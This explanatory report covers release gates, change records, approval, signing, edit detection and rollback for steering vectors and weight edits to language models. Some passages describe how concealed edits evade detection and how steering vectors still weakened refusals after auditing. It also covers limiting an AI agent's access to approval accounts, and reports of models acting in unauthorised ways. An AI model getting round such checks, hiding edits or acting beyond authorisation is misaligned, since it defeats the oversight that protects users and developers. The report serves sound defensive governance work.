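Test prompts that share a source aren't independent. Schröder's 889 items came from only 25 templates. In one comparison, a newly trained version gained 93 items and lost 39. If the items were independent, that would happen by chance less than once in 600,000 tries. When Schröder allowed for the shared templates, the 95% interval for the gain included zero. Sets of harmful prompts often contain many wordings of the same request. If 400 prompts are 20 versions each of 20 requests, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the 400 prompts carry about as much information as 60 independent ones (400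 / (1 + 19 × 0.3)).

A release gate becomes less reliable if engineers tune the edit on its tests. An engineer who tries ten steering strengths and submits whichever one passes is more likely to get a pass by chance. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, all 100 candidate models were slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. Releasing any that passed an ordinary 5% test led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time. Testing each model at 0.05% instead (5% divided by 100) reduced this to 3.0%. The effect should be smaller in practice, because different strengths of one vector would give similar results. The simplest safeguard is to choose the edit on development prompts, freeze it and run the gate once. If the edit fails, the baseline stays in service, and the next attempt needs new test prompts.

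Choosing test prompts by how the original model answered them can distort the results. Schröder's first exam contained only items that the original model had failed when the exam was assembled. After one round of training, the number of right answers rose from 12 to between 92 and 131. On a fresh exam without that selection, the share of right answers rose only from 8.3% to 8.7%. The same mistake could make a harmless edit look dangerous, because if a gate includes only requests that the baseline happened to refuse, random variation can only make the edited model look worse.

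### How small losses add up

If each edit is compared only with the previous version and passes if it loses less than one point, ten edits can together lose almost ten points. The FDA's device plans guard against this kind of gradual decline, which drug researchers call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software with a five-point margin. Updates alternated between lowering sensitivity by 2.5 points while raising specificity by 1.25, and doing the reverse, so every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version consistently let both measures decline.

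Comparing only with the first version has a different weakness. In another simulation, the software improved for 15 rounds and then alternately got worse and better. The policy approved almost every update, because even versions that had lost much of the improvement compared well with the original. Two policies that compared each update with every earlier approved version controlled the errors better, although the first policy gave the highest average performance in this simulation.

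For frequent edits, a simpler version of this is the double comparison recommended earlier, which tests each edited model against both the current release and a fixed reference model. Each comparison needs its own margin. With a two-point margin against the reference, small losses over a long series of edits can't add up to ten points. The company should change the reference only after a full review, or losses will start to accumulate again.

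*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier safeguards against bio-creep assume the data distribution doesn't change. Jailbreaks keep changing, so engineers have to rerun the reference on each new set of jailbreaks.

### A written release gate

Schröder's paper includes one of the few published gates with numerical limits for a modified language model. The gate applies to newly trained adapters, which must pass all four of its checks.

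| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Improvement | A one-sided exact paired test must show a gain at the 5% level, with related items counting once |
| Retention | Accuracy on each earlier release's tests may fall by at most 5 points |
| General tasks | Accuracy on a frozen set may fall by at most 2 points |
| Serving | The server must report the right adapter and match at least 75% of up to eight earlier answers |

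A check that nobody ran counts as a failure, which is a good rule for any gate. The limits on losses are weaker than they look because they apply to the measured drop, not to an upper bound on it. In the 512-example simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a rule that limited only the measured drop released a slightly unacceptable model about 41% of the time. None of the four checks measures refusals.

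The general test was also too small at first. It had 40 questions, so losing one correct answer lowered the score by 2.5 points, and the two-point limit allowed no net loss. Schröder added a 200-question version, on which the limit allows a net loss of four correct answers.

The main experiments used a simpler gate, which accepted any candidate with a net gain on development tests and in practice rejected none. A gate requiring statistical significance would have rejected one candidate that gained 99 items and lost 55 on the separate exam, because its development result, 25 gained and 19 lost, was far from significant.

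For a vector that makes a model answer in JSON, a company might write a gate like this. The numbers are invented.

| Test | Rule |
|---|---|
| Valid JSON | The lower bound on the gain is above zero |
| Plain harmful requests | The upper bound on the loss is below 1 point against the current release and 2 points against the fixed reference |
| Jailbreaks | The same, with limits of 2 and 3 points |
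| Requests for help with mass-casualty weapons | No harmful answer in 3,000 |
| General ability | The upper bound on the loss is below 2 points |
| Tone, topics and other open-ended differences | Advisory |

### Who should set the margins?

Statistics can show whether an edit meets a margin, but choosing the margin is a judgement about harm. The FDA illustrates this with reteplase, a drug for heart attacks. Earlier trials showed that the existing drug, streptokinase, reduced deaths by about 2.6 percentage points, and by at least 2.1 on a cautious estimate. The clinical judgement was that a replacement should keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, so the margin was 1.05 points.

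A rule that only required an edit to keep half the benefit of safety training would be far too lenient for refusals. Suppose safety training reduced a model's harmful answers from 60% to 2% of requests. An edit that kept half of that improvement could give harmful answers to 31%. The European Medicines Agency likewise says of drugs that a large benefit doesn't make a large loss acceptable.

It makes sense to set the margin by how many extra harmful answers it would allow. If a service receives 100,000 harmful requests a month, a margin of one percentage point allows up to 1,000 more of them to succeed. That might be tolerable for requests for mild insults, but not for requests for help with weapons. The people responsible for safety should set the margin with experts in the relevant harm before anyone runs the tests. The team that built the edit can advise them, but it has an interest in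 a wide margin.

The agency also says that if a trial of practical size can't rule out an important loss, researchers shouldn't choose a wider margin just because it is achievable. They also shouldn't widen the margin in advance because they expect the new drug to have other advantages. A team with only 400 prompts therefore can't justify a four-point margin by saying that it has too few prompts or that JSON is useful.

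### The cost of blocking useful edits

Strict gates also stop good changes. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and tested updates with a three-point tolerance. The gate rejected every proposed update, even though the updates were slightly more accurate on average than the old network. The test used only 35 to 37 examples of each digit, and with so few examples, the cautious statistical bound they chose allows about 41 points for chance.

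Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared several gates for AI agents that repeatedly revise their own prompts, memory and tools. A greedy gate accepted any change that scored higher on a sample of tasks, and on average 45.6% of the changes it accepted brought no real improvement. With their own gate, TRUST, the share was 2.8%. TRUST divides a limited error allowance across all rounds and requires more evidence when test questions are reused. Two stricter gates accepted only three changes in about 1,800 decisions.

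TRUST accepted 11–21% of the changes that would have helped, depending on the task and model, while the greedy gate accepted 38–60%. TRUST still gained slightly more on average (24.8 points against 23.6) because it avoided most of the setbacks. This is encouraging, but the tests measured ability, and TRUST allowed losses of up to ten points. A gate with a one-point margin on refusals would need far more data to accept as many useful changes.

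Matching a release gate's strictness to the risk can limit its drawbacks. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends stricter release rules for agents with high-impact tools and looser ones for read-only assistants.

The hardest case is an edit that repairs a dangerous fault. A non-inferiority test keeps the baseline in service when the evidence is weak, but this makes sense only if the baseline is acceptable. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 5% of conversations about suicide, and a steering vector cuts this to 1%, but the company doesn't yet have enough test prompts to rule out a one-percentage-point drop in refusals elsewhere. Blocking the edit would leave a known harm in place to avoid a possible one. The company could apply the vector only to conversations about suicide, which would reduce the testing needed for other requests, or return to an earlier version without the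 fault. If neither is possible, releasing the repair before the tests are complete may be the safer choice, if someone with the authority to waive a failed test makes that decision openly.

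## What should the record of an edit contain, and who should approve it?

The change record should let an engineer rebuild the edit, repeat its tests and remove it without the author's help. At least one person who didn't build the edit should approve it. For a routine edit, that can be another engineer working with automated tests. An edit that could affect refusals or honesty also needs approval from safety specialists. No standard prescribes the fields or approvers for model edits, so the recommendations in this section draw on the failures described so far and on practice in software and banking.

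### What goes in the change record

The table shows a record for an invented vector that makes a customer-support model answer in JSON.

| Field | Example entry | Why reviewers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | More valid JSON for customers who select JSON output | It defines success and exposes later misuse |
| Baseline model | Support model 4.2, with a fingerprint of its weights file | The same vector can act differently on another model |
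| Layers and matrices | Residual stream after layer 14; no weights change | Engineers know where to look and which other edits act there |
| Vector and strength | File json-v3, 4,096 numbers, strength 4 | Strength 6 would be a different, untested edit |
| Source data and code | 400 prompts with and without an instruction to use JSON; exact version of the script | Others can rebuild the vector and check the prompts for bias |
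| Conditions of use | Only when a customer selects JSON, with no other vector active | Tests cover these conditions and no others |
| Expected side effects | Weaker refusals, because answers can't open with an apology | Testers know what to look for first |
| Test results | Valid JSON up from 71% to 86%; upper bound on lost refusals 0.8 points for plain requests (limit 1) and 1.2 for jailbreaks (limit 2) | The approver can compare them with the limits |
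| Known limits | Leaves out warnings in health answers, so health products may not use it | Sales and support staff won't promise too much |
| Expiry date | After 90 days, or when the baseline changes | Someone has to renew the edit or remove it |
| Rollback plan | Switch the vector off and rely on a written instruction to use JSON | Staff don't have to invent a plan during an incident |
| Notice to users | "JSON mode has changed. Answers may be shorter and may omit warnings." | Customers can trace a new fault to the right cause |
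| Decisions | Names of the author and every reviewer; the safety lead's approval; one hold and how it ended | Someone is accountable |

For a weight edit, the record should name the edited matrix and list every earlier edit to the same weights. A reviewer who sees only the latest ten ROME edits can't tell that the model has already had 90.

The author should fill in the expected side effects before running the tests, because afterwards it is too easy to describe whatever turned up as expected. The company could also compare these predictions with the results over many edits to learn how well its engineers predict side effects.

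The record should include an expiry date, even for an edit that works. Old refusal results become less informative as attackers invent new jailbreaks, and staff forget what they have installed. Knight Capital's Power Peg function, for example, caused damage nine years after the company stopped using it.

The notice to users should describe the effect of the edit but needn't give the layer or strength. Users need to know that warnings may be missing, while the technical details would mostly help people attack the model. Anthropic's reversal over Fable 5 shows how badly users can react when a company leaves out the effect.

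The script that builds the vector can fill in the baseline, location, strength and code version, and the test system can add the results. The author then has to write only the parts that need judgement. Writing the whole record by hand would be a lot of paperwork for a vector that took an hour to make.

### Which edits need the most review?

A company can save its reviewers' time by sorting edits into tiers. It should sort them by the behaviour they could affect, since the number of weights changed is a poor guide to risk. In this proposal, each tier also requires the reviewers listed in the rows above it.

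| Tier | Typical edits | Reviewers added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Another format vector within a plan the company has already approved | One other engineer and the automated release gate |
| Standard | The first vector of a new kind, a factual edit, a change of tone | A tester from outside the author's team |
| Sensitive | Edits meant or expected to change refusals, honesty, sycophancy or advice to vulnerable people | Red-teamers, an expert in the relevant harm, and a safety lead who can refuse the release |
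| Concealed or limiting | Edits that users can't see, or that make some answers worse on purpose | A senior executive and someone who represents customers |

The hypothetical JSON vector has a harmless purpose, but it is sensitive because its record lists weaker refusals as an expected side effect. Once reviewers have approved it, they could approve a plan for similar vectors, with fixed limits on lost refusals. A later XML vector within that plan would be routine because the sensitive review would already have covered the risk, but it would still have to pass the refusal tests. The last tier exists because Anthropic's technical testing of its hidden Fable 5 safeguard didn't show whether customers would accept it.

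A warning sign should move an edit up a tier, but a reassuring sign shouldn't move it down. For example, engineers can quickly compute a vector's overlap with the model's refusal direction. A large overlap is a good reason to call in red-teamers, but a small one is weak evidence that the edit is safe, because steering vectors still weakened refusals after auditors had removed the overlap.

Authors have an incentive to choose the lowest tier for their edits, so the approver should confirm the choice. The company can also give a random sample of routine edits the full review that sensitive edits receive. If 5% of routine edits belonged in a higher tier, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

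### Separating the author from the approver

Separation of duties means that no one person controls a change from beginning to end. NIST describes a version in which the people who manage changes are not directly involved in developing the system. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, a copy of another NIST control, describes a stricter version called dual authorisation, which allows a change only if two qualified people approve and implement it. It also suggests rotating this duty to make collusion harder.

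A written rule is not enough. Someone changed Grok's prompt without the review that xAI required. One enhancement in Open Security Architecture's *CM-03 Configuration Change Control* automatically blocks a change until it has the necessary approvals. For a steering vector, this means the serving system won't load the file without them.

If an AI agent builds an edit, the company should treat the agent as an author. The agent can help review other edits, but it shouldn't have access to any account that can record an approval. A second copy of the same model isn't an independent reviewer, because it would probably miss the same errors.

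American bank regulators use the term *effective challenge* for critical review by objective experts. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, lists what these reviewers need: expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. The guidance is not binding and excludes generative AI, but the list is still useful. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI overruled the doubts of testers who had the expertise but lacked the standing to change the decision.

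One way to give testers that standing is to let any assigned reviewer put a release on hold, even if no test has failed. The reviewer writes a short reason and attaches an example. The hold ends when someone tests the concern on new prompts and finds no serious problem, when the author fixes the edit, or when a named executive overrides the reviewer in writing.

In the invented record, a tester noticed that the JSON format had no field for warnings, so the model had stopped telling people with worrying symptoms to see a doctor. None of the planned tests measured this. The company barred health products from using the vector, and the tester lifted the hold.

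Holds like this will sometimes delay a good edit because of a vague worry. The delay usually does little harm because the baseline stays in use, and requiring an example should discourage the vaguest objections.

The company also needs a waiver procedure for releasing an edit that has failed a test or hasn't finished its tests. The record should state which test the edit failed and by how much, why the company is releasing it anyway, who accepted the risk and when the waiver ends. The Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent need may justify using a model before validation is complete. It recommends telling the people affected about the model's limitations and either restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

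The manager whose deadline depends on the release shouldn't sign the waiver. Someone should also count waivers. If half of all releases need one for the same test, the limit is wrong, the test is bad, or the gate no longer controls what gets released.

### Does approval by outsiders prevent failures?

The best-known evidence on whether formal approval prevents failures comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google research programme that surveys people who build and run software. In DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if an outside board or a senior manager had to approve significant changes. The researchers found no evidence that formal approval was associated with lower failure rates. It was associated with slower, larger and less frequent releases, which were in turn associated with more failures.

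The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against approval steps than it seems, because DORA's measure of performance includes speed, and approval takes time by design. The finding on failure rates is more relevant here, but it is a correlation from a survey. DORA observes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals. The organisations with the most fragile systems would then also have the most approval boards, which could hide a real benefit of approval.

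The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed technology changes at financial firms and found that firms with strong governance and risk management had more successful changes. It was more critical of change boards. According to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), the boards approved over 90% of the major changes the FCA reviewed, and some had never rejected one.

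A useful board can still have a high approval rate. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, so even a board that foresaw every failure might have approved about 96% of major changes. People may also drop or fix weak proposals because they know a board will review them.

Forrester's *The New Change Management* helps reconcile these results. In the analyst firm's survey, effective change management correlated strongly with service availability, but sending every change to a board did not correlate with availability or failure rates. The problem may therefore be using the same heavy process for every change.

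DORA's *Streamlining change approval* instead proposes that a colleague review each change as part of normal development, while automated tests and monitoring catch faults early. High-risk changes get extra scrutiny, and boards coordinate teams and decide difficult trade-offs between speed and risk. The tiers proposed above follow the same pattern.

Peer review works less well for model edits than for code, because a programmer can often spot a mistake by reading a changed line, but nobody can tell by reading 4,096 numbers that they weaken refusals. The reviewer has to check how the edit was made, tested and configured. For example, they might notice that none of the 400 source prompts called for a refusal, or that the tests used a lower strength than the settings file specifies.

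Monitoring is also weaker for model edits, because DORA's approach depends on finding bad changes quickly and a successful jailbreak triggers no alert. Automated gates carry over best because they test the model's behaviour directly, but they miss problems the tests don't cover.

These points don't justify a traditional board, whose members can't interpret the vector either. Having senior managers review a page of averages probably adds little. Outside reviewers are worth waiting for when they do work that the author's team can't, such as attacking the edited model or judging whether medical advice is dangerous.

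The small releases that DORA favours seem to suit models. When a release contains one edit, engineers know what caused any new behaviour. But each release needs its own tests and enough fresh prompts, and AI tools that write edits will add to this load. Later DORA research found that a rising volume of changes leads to instability without controls such as strong automated testing (Google Cloud, 2025). These findings all concern conventional software. Nobody seems to have compared approval processes for model edits, so the case for any particular process relies on analogy.

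### An emergency route

Sometimes a fault is hurting users and a full review would take too long. An older version of the NIST text, reproduced by Open Security Architecture, includes emergency changes in the change control process. DORA advises making the ordinary process fast enough to handle emergency changes too. That is realistic for a routine vector with automated tests, but not for an edit that needs a week of red-teaming.

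For those edits, a company could use these rules:

1. Staff first consider whether they can switch something off or return to an approved version, since this adds no new behaviour.
2. If they need a new edit, two people approve it, one of them from the safety team.
3. The edit must pass a short fixed set of refusal and general tests, and it applies to as few conversations as possible.
4. It switches itself off after 72 hours unless the full review has approved it by then.
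5. Reviewers judge it as a new proposal, and separately ask why the emergency arose.

The automatic cut-off is there because nobody has a reason to finish reviewing an emergency edit that seems to work. If switching off the edit would bring back a serious harm, the responsible executive can sign a waiver to keep it on for a few more days.

Urgent changes can still be made carefully. In FCA figures reported by Pinsent Masons, 1.5% of emergency changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. The FCA suggested that firms may have been more alert to the risks of emergency changes. But the two groups probably contained different kinds of change, and the firms counted visible incidents, which an edit that weakens a model's refusals might never cause.

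### How do reviewers know that the approved edit is the one in service?

A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, can be used to check whether two files are the same. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size. Changing a single number in a vector gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the change record contains the approved file's hash, every server can recalculate the hash before loading the vector and reject a file that doesn't match.

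A hash doesn't show who approved the file, and someone who can replace the vector may also be able to replace the hash in the record. A digital signature addresses both problems. The approver signs the hash with a private key, and the servers check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key can change the file but can't produce a valid signature for it.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has adapted this method to machine learning. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) presents a free tool that signs and verifies models of any size and format. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users can check whether a model was signed by the person or organisation that claims to have signed it. According to OpenSSF's *Google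 Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025), two large model catalogues, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, now include the signature format.

When a company edits a model, it should sign a list of the hashes of the change record and everything that shapes the model's answers: the weights, the vector, the settings, the system prompt and the serving code. If it signs only the vector file and keeps the vector's strength in a separate settings file, someone could change the strength from 4 to 40 and the signature would still be valid. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, similarly aims to make a model's accompanying records tamper-proof.

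Under NIST control CM-14, an organisation blocks the installation of chosen software unless it has verified the software's signature. Applied to edits, this control would stop an unsigned vector from reaching users even if an engineer copied it to the right folder.

A signature shows where a file came from and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. It doesn't show that the edit is safe, and it can't be trusted if the author can use the approver's key. The private key should therefore be kept in a separate system that signs only after both approvals. Few people should be able to change that system or the public keys on the servers. Engineers can also send each server a few fixed prompts and compare its token scores with those of the approved version, in case the running program differs from the files on disk.

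### Can anyone detect an undisclosed edit?

A company that has kept its baseline weights can find an edit by subtracting them from the current weights. After one ROME edit, the difference is zero everywhere except in one matrix, where it has rank one. If the record lists only that edit, any other difference means the record is incomplete. Engineers should make this comparison before compressing the model, because rounding changes many weights at once.

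Detecting an edit is much harder without the baseline, for example when a company downloads an open model that a stranger may have altered. Paul Youssef and colleagues studied this problem in *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024). They edited facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, then trained a simple classifier on the model's activations and next-token probabilities to tell edited facts from unedited ones. The classifier needed only 126 examples, largely because some editing methods make a model unusually confident about the new fact.

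The team scored the classifier by F1, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of edits it finds. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Editing method | F1 across two models and two datasets |
|---|---|
| ROME | 91–98% |
| MEMIT | 74–89% |
| MEND | 54–81% |
| MALMEN | 62–76% |

MEND and MALMEN use a second network to calculate the weight changes, and their edits leave subtler traces. The classifier also worked on instruction-tuned versions of the models it was trained on. But the user has to know which editing method to look for and supply the facts to check.

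Even a classifier that matched the best of these results would raise many false alarms in practice. In one test on GPT-J, with equal numbers of edited and unedited facts, the classifier found 97.4% of ROME edits, and its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 1.4% of unedited facts. If someone had edited only one fact in 1,000, about 14 of every 15 alarms would be false.

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, the same group removed the need for a list of suspect facts. To trace an edit, they trained part of a model to predict the new answer, such as "Paris", from an edited matrix. To reverse one, they split the edited matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered from strongest to weakest, and deleted the strongest few. ROME has to make the new fact very prominent, so those few matrices contain much of the edit.

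| Edit | New answer named | Original next word restored, at best |
|---|---|---|
| ROME on GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 94.5% |
| ROME on GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% |
| ROME on Llama-3-8B | 96.5% | 80.0% |
| ROME on Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 62.9% |
| AlphaEdit on GPT-2 XL | 1.9% | 81% |
| AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B | 2.8% | 64% |

Tracing fails almost completely on AlphaEdit edits, which make the new fact less prominent. Reversing these edits also required deleting 475 pieces of each matrix in GPT-2 XL and 2,162 in Llama-3, compared with 15 or fewer for ROME. The researchers chose how many pieces to delete by comparing results with the original model's answers, which a real investigator wouldn't have. Finding no edit with these methods is therefore weak evidence that nobody has edited a model.

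Youssef and three co-authors later found in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that ROME and MEMIT edits depend on a common set of weights. A single on-off mask that they trained over the edited weights reversed more than 70% of edits not used in its training. Applying the mask during editing cut the success rate from 98% to 38%, so it might also help protect a model against unwanted edits.

*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) shows that comparing weights from before and after an edit can also reveal the data that the edit was supposed to erase. This is a reason for companies that publish their weights not to rely on edits to hide private information. Auditors could use the same technique to check that an update does only what its record describes.

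These methods all check for weight edits, so they miss steering vectors, which leave the weights unchanged. Customers who see only a model's answers have even less evidence. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests whether a provider is secretly answering some requests with a different model. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. That is good for a test that uses only text, but 10% is more than 300 times the share of traffic that Anthropic expected its first Fable 5 safeguard to affect.

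## How can an edit be withdrawn if it goes wrong?

A company can withdraw a steering vector by switching it off, and the model then computes its answers as it did before, provided nothing else has changed. To withdraw a weight edit, the company should restore a saved copy of the baseline weights, because subtracting the edit may not return them exactly. Neither step affects anything that has already left the company's servers, so the harm from a faulty edit also depends on how many users receive it and how soon someone notices.

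### Switching off a steering vector

Setting the steering strength to zero restores the original activations, and the weights need no repair because steering doesn't change them. Ko and Chen (2026) built vLLM Hook, a plug-in that lets the serving program vLLM steer a model according to a configuration file. With a design like this, withdrawing a steering vector should take little more than changing that file.

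A conversation already under way is harder to restore. To save time, a server stores the attention blocks' intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) steers models by changing this cache once, which affects every later token that draws on it. Results cached while an ordinary steering vector was active could likewise affect later tokens after the vector is removed. In *Present but Rescaled*, a study of steered agents, Pinto (2026) avoided this by having the model reprocess the whole transcript at every turn.

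Some servers also reuse cached results across requests that begin with the same text, such as a system prompt. In the vLLM forum thread *How to adjust prefix-caching timeout*, a user reports that requests with the same opening all produced endless repetition until a slight change to the system prompt. The user suspected the cache but had not confirmed the cause. Clearing every cache during a rollback is still worthwhile because it takes little effort. The transcript will still contain text that the steered model wrote, so affected users may need to start a new conversation.

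*MidSteer* (2026) explains that some kinds of steering can be written directly into the weight matrices, which avoids extra computation while the model runs. A developer that does this can no longer simply switch the steering off, and has to withdraw it as it would a weight edit.

### Why subtraction is a poor way to undo a weight edit

Take a matrix with 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, the size of an MLP matrix in Llama-3-8B.

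| What the company saves | Numbers | Size at 16 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| A steering vector | 4,096 | 8 KB |
| A rank-one edit (one column and one row) | 4,096 + 14,336 = 18,432 | 37 KB |
| The whole matrix | 4,096 × 14,336 ≈ 58.7 million | 117 MB |
| All 8 billion weights | 8 billion | 16 GB |

A saved copy of the original matrix is a more reliable way to undo the edit than subtracting the rank-one change, because rounding can prevent subtraction from restoring the original weights exactly. The matrix is over 3,000 times larger than the rank-one file, but at 117 MB it still takes little storage.

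Subtracting an edit may not restore the original weights. Developers often store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with gaps between neighbouring values. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, put the gap at about 0.4–0.8% of a weight's size. Suppose a weight is exactly 1. The next value up is 1.0078 and the next value down is 0.9961. If an edit adds 0.003, the result rounds back to 1 and the weight doesn't change. If an engineer later subtracts 0.003 to undo the edit, the result is 0.997, which rounds to 0.9961, so the weight ends up lower than it was before the edit.

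Most weights would round back correctly, because the gaps above and below them are equal. The error is much larger if the engineer keeps the result at higher precision, or tries to cancel the edit by loading it again with the opposite sign. Sandha and colleagues merged a small adapter into a BF16 model with 120 billion weights. After rounding, the change to the weights was only 34% as large as the adapter's update, and the cosine between the two was about 0.26. Their experiments don't include subtraction, but its effect follows from those figures. If the update has size 1, subtracting all of it from the rounded weights leaves an error of

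√(0.34² + 1² − 2 × 0.34 × 0.26) ≈ 0.97.

The merged weights were 0.34 from the baseline, and the "restored" ones would be almost three times as far away.

Rounding differences can show up in a model's answers. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), researchers merged 51 adapters into the BF16 weights of two small models and compared each merged model with its unmerged version. Each pair's answers agreed on 92.4% to 99.1% of 3,406 prompts. Only three merged models met the study's standard of at least 99% agreement and no more than a two-point change in any main result.

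A company that restores a saved file avoids these problems, and can confirm the result by checking the file's hash against the baseline's record. The saved copy should be read-only and separate from the files engineers work on. Bakshi (2025), in *TIL*, found that using a popular library to merge an adapter overwrote the base model in memory. The company also has to restore the settings and system prompt that belong with the weights, because a partial reversal can make a fault worse, as it did when Knight Capital's spread the fault to seven more servers.

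### Removing the third of ten edits

If the last of ten edits goes wrong, engineers can restore the matrix they saved after the ninth. Withdrawing the third is harder, because they calculated the seven later edits on weights that included it. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) expresses this dependence as a formula in which each edit's input is the previously edited model. In ROME, the dependence comes from the term v − Wk, where W contains every earlier edit.

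Subtracting an edit can break a later one, as the two-dimensional example from the first section shows. The first edit was meant for the input (1, 0), but it also changed the output for (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 1.4). Suppose a second edit is meant to make that output (1.6, 0.8). It has to add (1, −0.6), where the −0.6 cancels the first edit's side effect. If an engineer then subtracts the first edit, the side effect disappears but the −0.6 remains, so the output becomes (1.6, 0.2) instead of the intended (1.6, 0.8).

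Removing the third edit properly means rebuilding the model:

1. Restore the baseline, or the copy saved after the second edit.
2. Reapply the first two edits if the copy doesn't already contain them.
3. Recalculate edits four to ten in order, each on the new weights.
4. Run all the release tests, because nobody has tested this model before.

The tests run after a withdrawal should cover every remaining edit, because withdrawing one edit can change the model's answer to a question about another. *WilKE* (2024) describes one edit that makes Hamlet a work written in French and a later one that makes Shakespeare a German writer. The second edit could change the result of the first, so that the model says Hamlet was written in German. After thousands of edits, some may have failed even before the withdrawal, since *HiEdit* (2026) found that earlier edits often fail under other methods.

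A company that downloaded an edited model may have no baseline to restore. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* describes an approximate reversal that removes all edits together. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove chosen edits. It splits the edited matrix into rank-one pieces and trains a filter to shrink the entries linked to the unwanted facts. The researchers made 100 edits and then tried to remove 50. For ROME edits to Mistral-7B, the resulting model predicted the same next word as the original model on 84% of the facts to be removed, and the same next word as the edited model on 90% of those meant to stay. For MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B, the figures were only 59% and 55%. Removing one edit at a time usually worked better. The method is worth trying when there is no other option, but it does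 not replace a saved copy of the original weights.

Edits are easier to withdraw if they were never merged into the model's weights. In *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026) keep each edit as a frozen adapter that the model uses only when the input closely matches a stored key. Deleting the key restores the original behaviour for those inputs and leaves the other edits working. They tested this on BERT, T5 and GPT-2 XL, which are small and old, but the principle doesn't depend on the model. A company could serve a ROME edit the same way, by keeping its 18,432 numbers in a separate file and adding their effect as the model runs. This would take a little extra computation, but the company could then switch the edit off.

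### What a rollback cannot undo

| What remains after the rollback | What the company can still do |
|---|---|
| Open weights that others have downloaded | Publish a warning and a corrected version |
| Models trained on the edited model's answers | Trace and remove those answers, then retrain |
| Stored conversations and saved memories | Label or delete them so that later models don't reuse them |
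| Actions such as sent emails, deleted files and purchases | Use logs to find and repair each one |
| Users who rely on the new behaviour | Give notice and offer another way to get it |

A faulty model can influence later models through training data it generated, even if they share none of its weights. Schröder trained a new adapter from the unmodified base model in each of three rounds, but kept adding to one pool of training programs. The first 300 came from the base model, the next 600 from the first adapter, and the last 1,200 from the second adapter, which had itself trained on the first 900. If the first adapter turned out to be faulty, deleting it would still leave 1,800 programs in the pool of 2,100 that it had influenced directly or indirectly. Their answers would still be right, because they came from running the programs in an interpreter. A company that trains on answers written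 by its edited model doesn't have that protection, so it should record which version wrote each answer.

As models use more tools, their actions are becoming a bigger part of the problem. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected, concerning or unauthorised behaviour by its models, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach*. Restoring an earlier version of a model stops further actions of that kind but doesn't reverse the ones already taken.

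Withdrawing an edit can also harm users who rely on it. The hypothetical JSON vector in the last section raised valid output from 71% to 86%. A customer who built software around it would see the failure rate jump from 14% to 29% as soon as the vector was removed. This is a reason to warn customers and help them adapt, but a weak reason to keep a vector that weakens refusals.

### Staged rollout

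Because some harm is permanent, the company should first release an edit to a small group of users. Software engineers call this first small release a canary. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as a partial, time-limited deployment followed by an evaluation, in which engineers compare the canary with a control group still using the old version. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents. That estimate is for ordinary software, where a failure often produces an error message.

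Several details of Google's method matter for model edits:

- Engineers should measure the two groups separately. If 5% of traffic goes to a version that fails 20% of the time, the overall failure rate rises by only one percentage point and may look like noise.
- A comparison of this week with last week is risky, because people use a service differently at different times.
- Two canaries at once can confuse each other's results, so it is better to run one at a time.
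- A canary's answer can change the user's next request, which may then go to the control. In a chatbot this happens constantly, so each conversation should stay with one version.

A company can also copy real requests to the edited model and discard its answers, so no user is exposed to a fault. This works well for single questions. In a longer conversation, the user is replying to the old model's answers, so the test doesn't show how the conversation would have gone with the edited model.

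An edit could be released in stages, first to staff, then to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. Each stage has to last long enough for the relevant harm to appear, and the two-day rollout of the GPT-4o update was too short for that.

### Will anyone notice a rare failure?

Suppose an edit causes a serious failure in one out of every 10,000 conversations, and the canary handles 50,000 conversations. The expected number of failures is five, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%, but the company can respond to a failure only if someone finds it.

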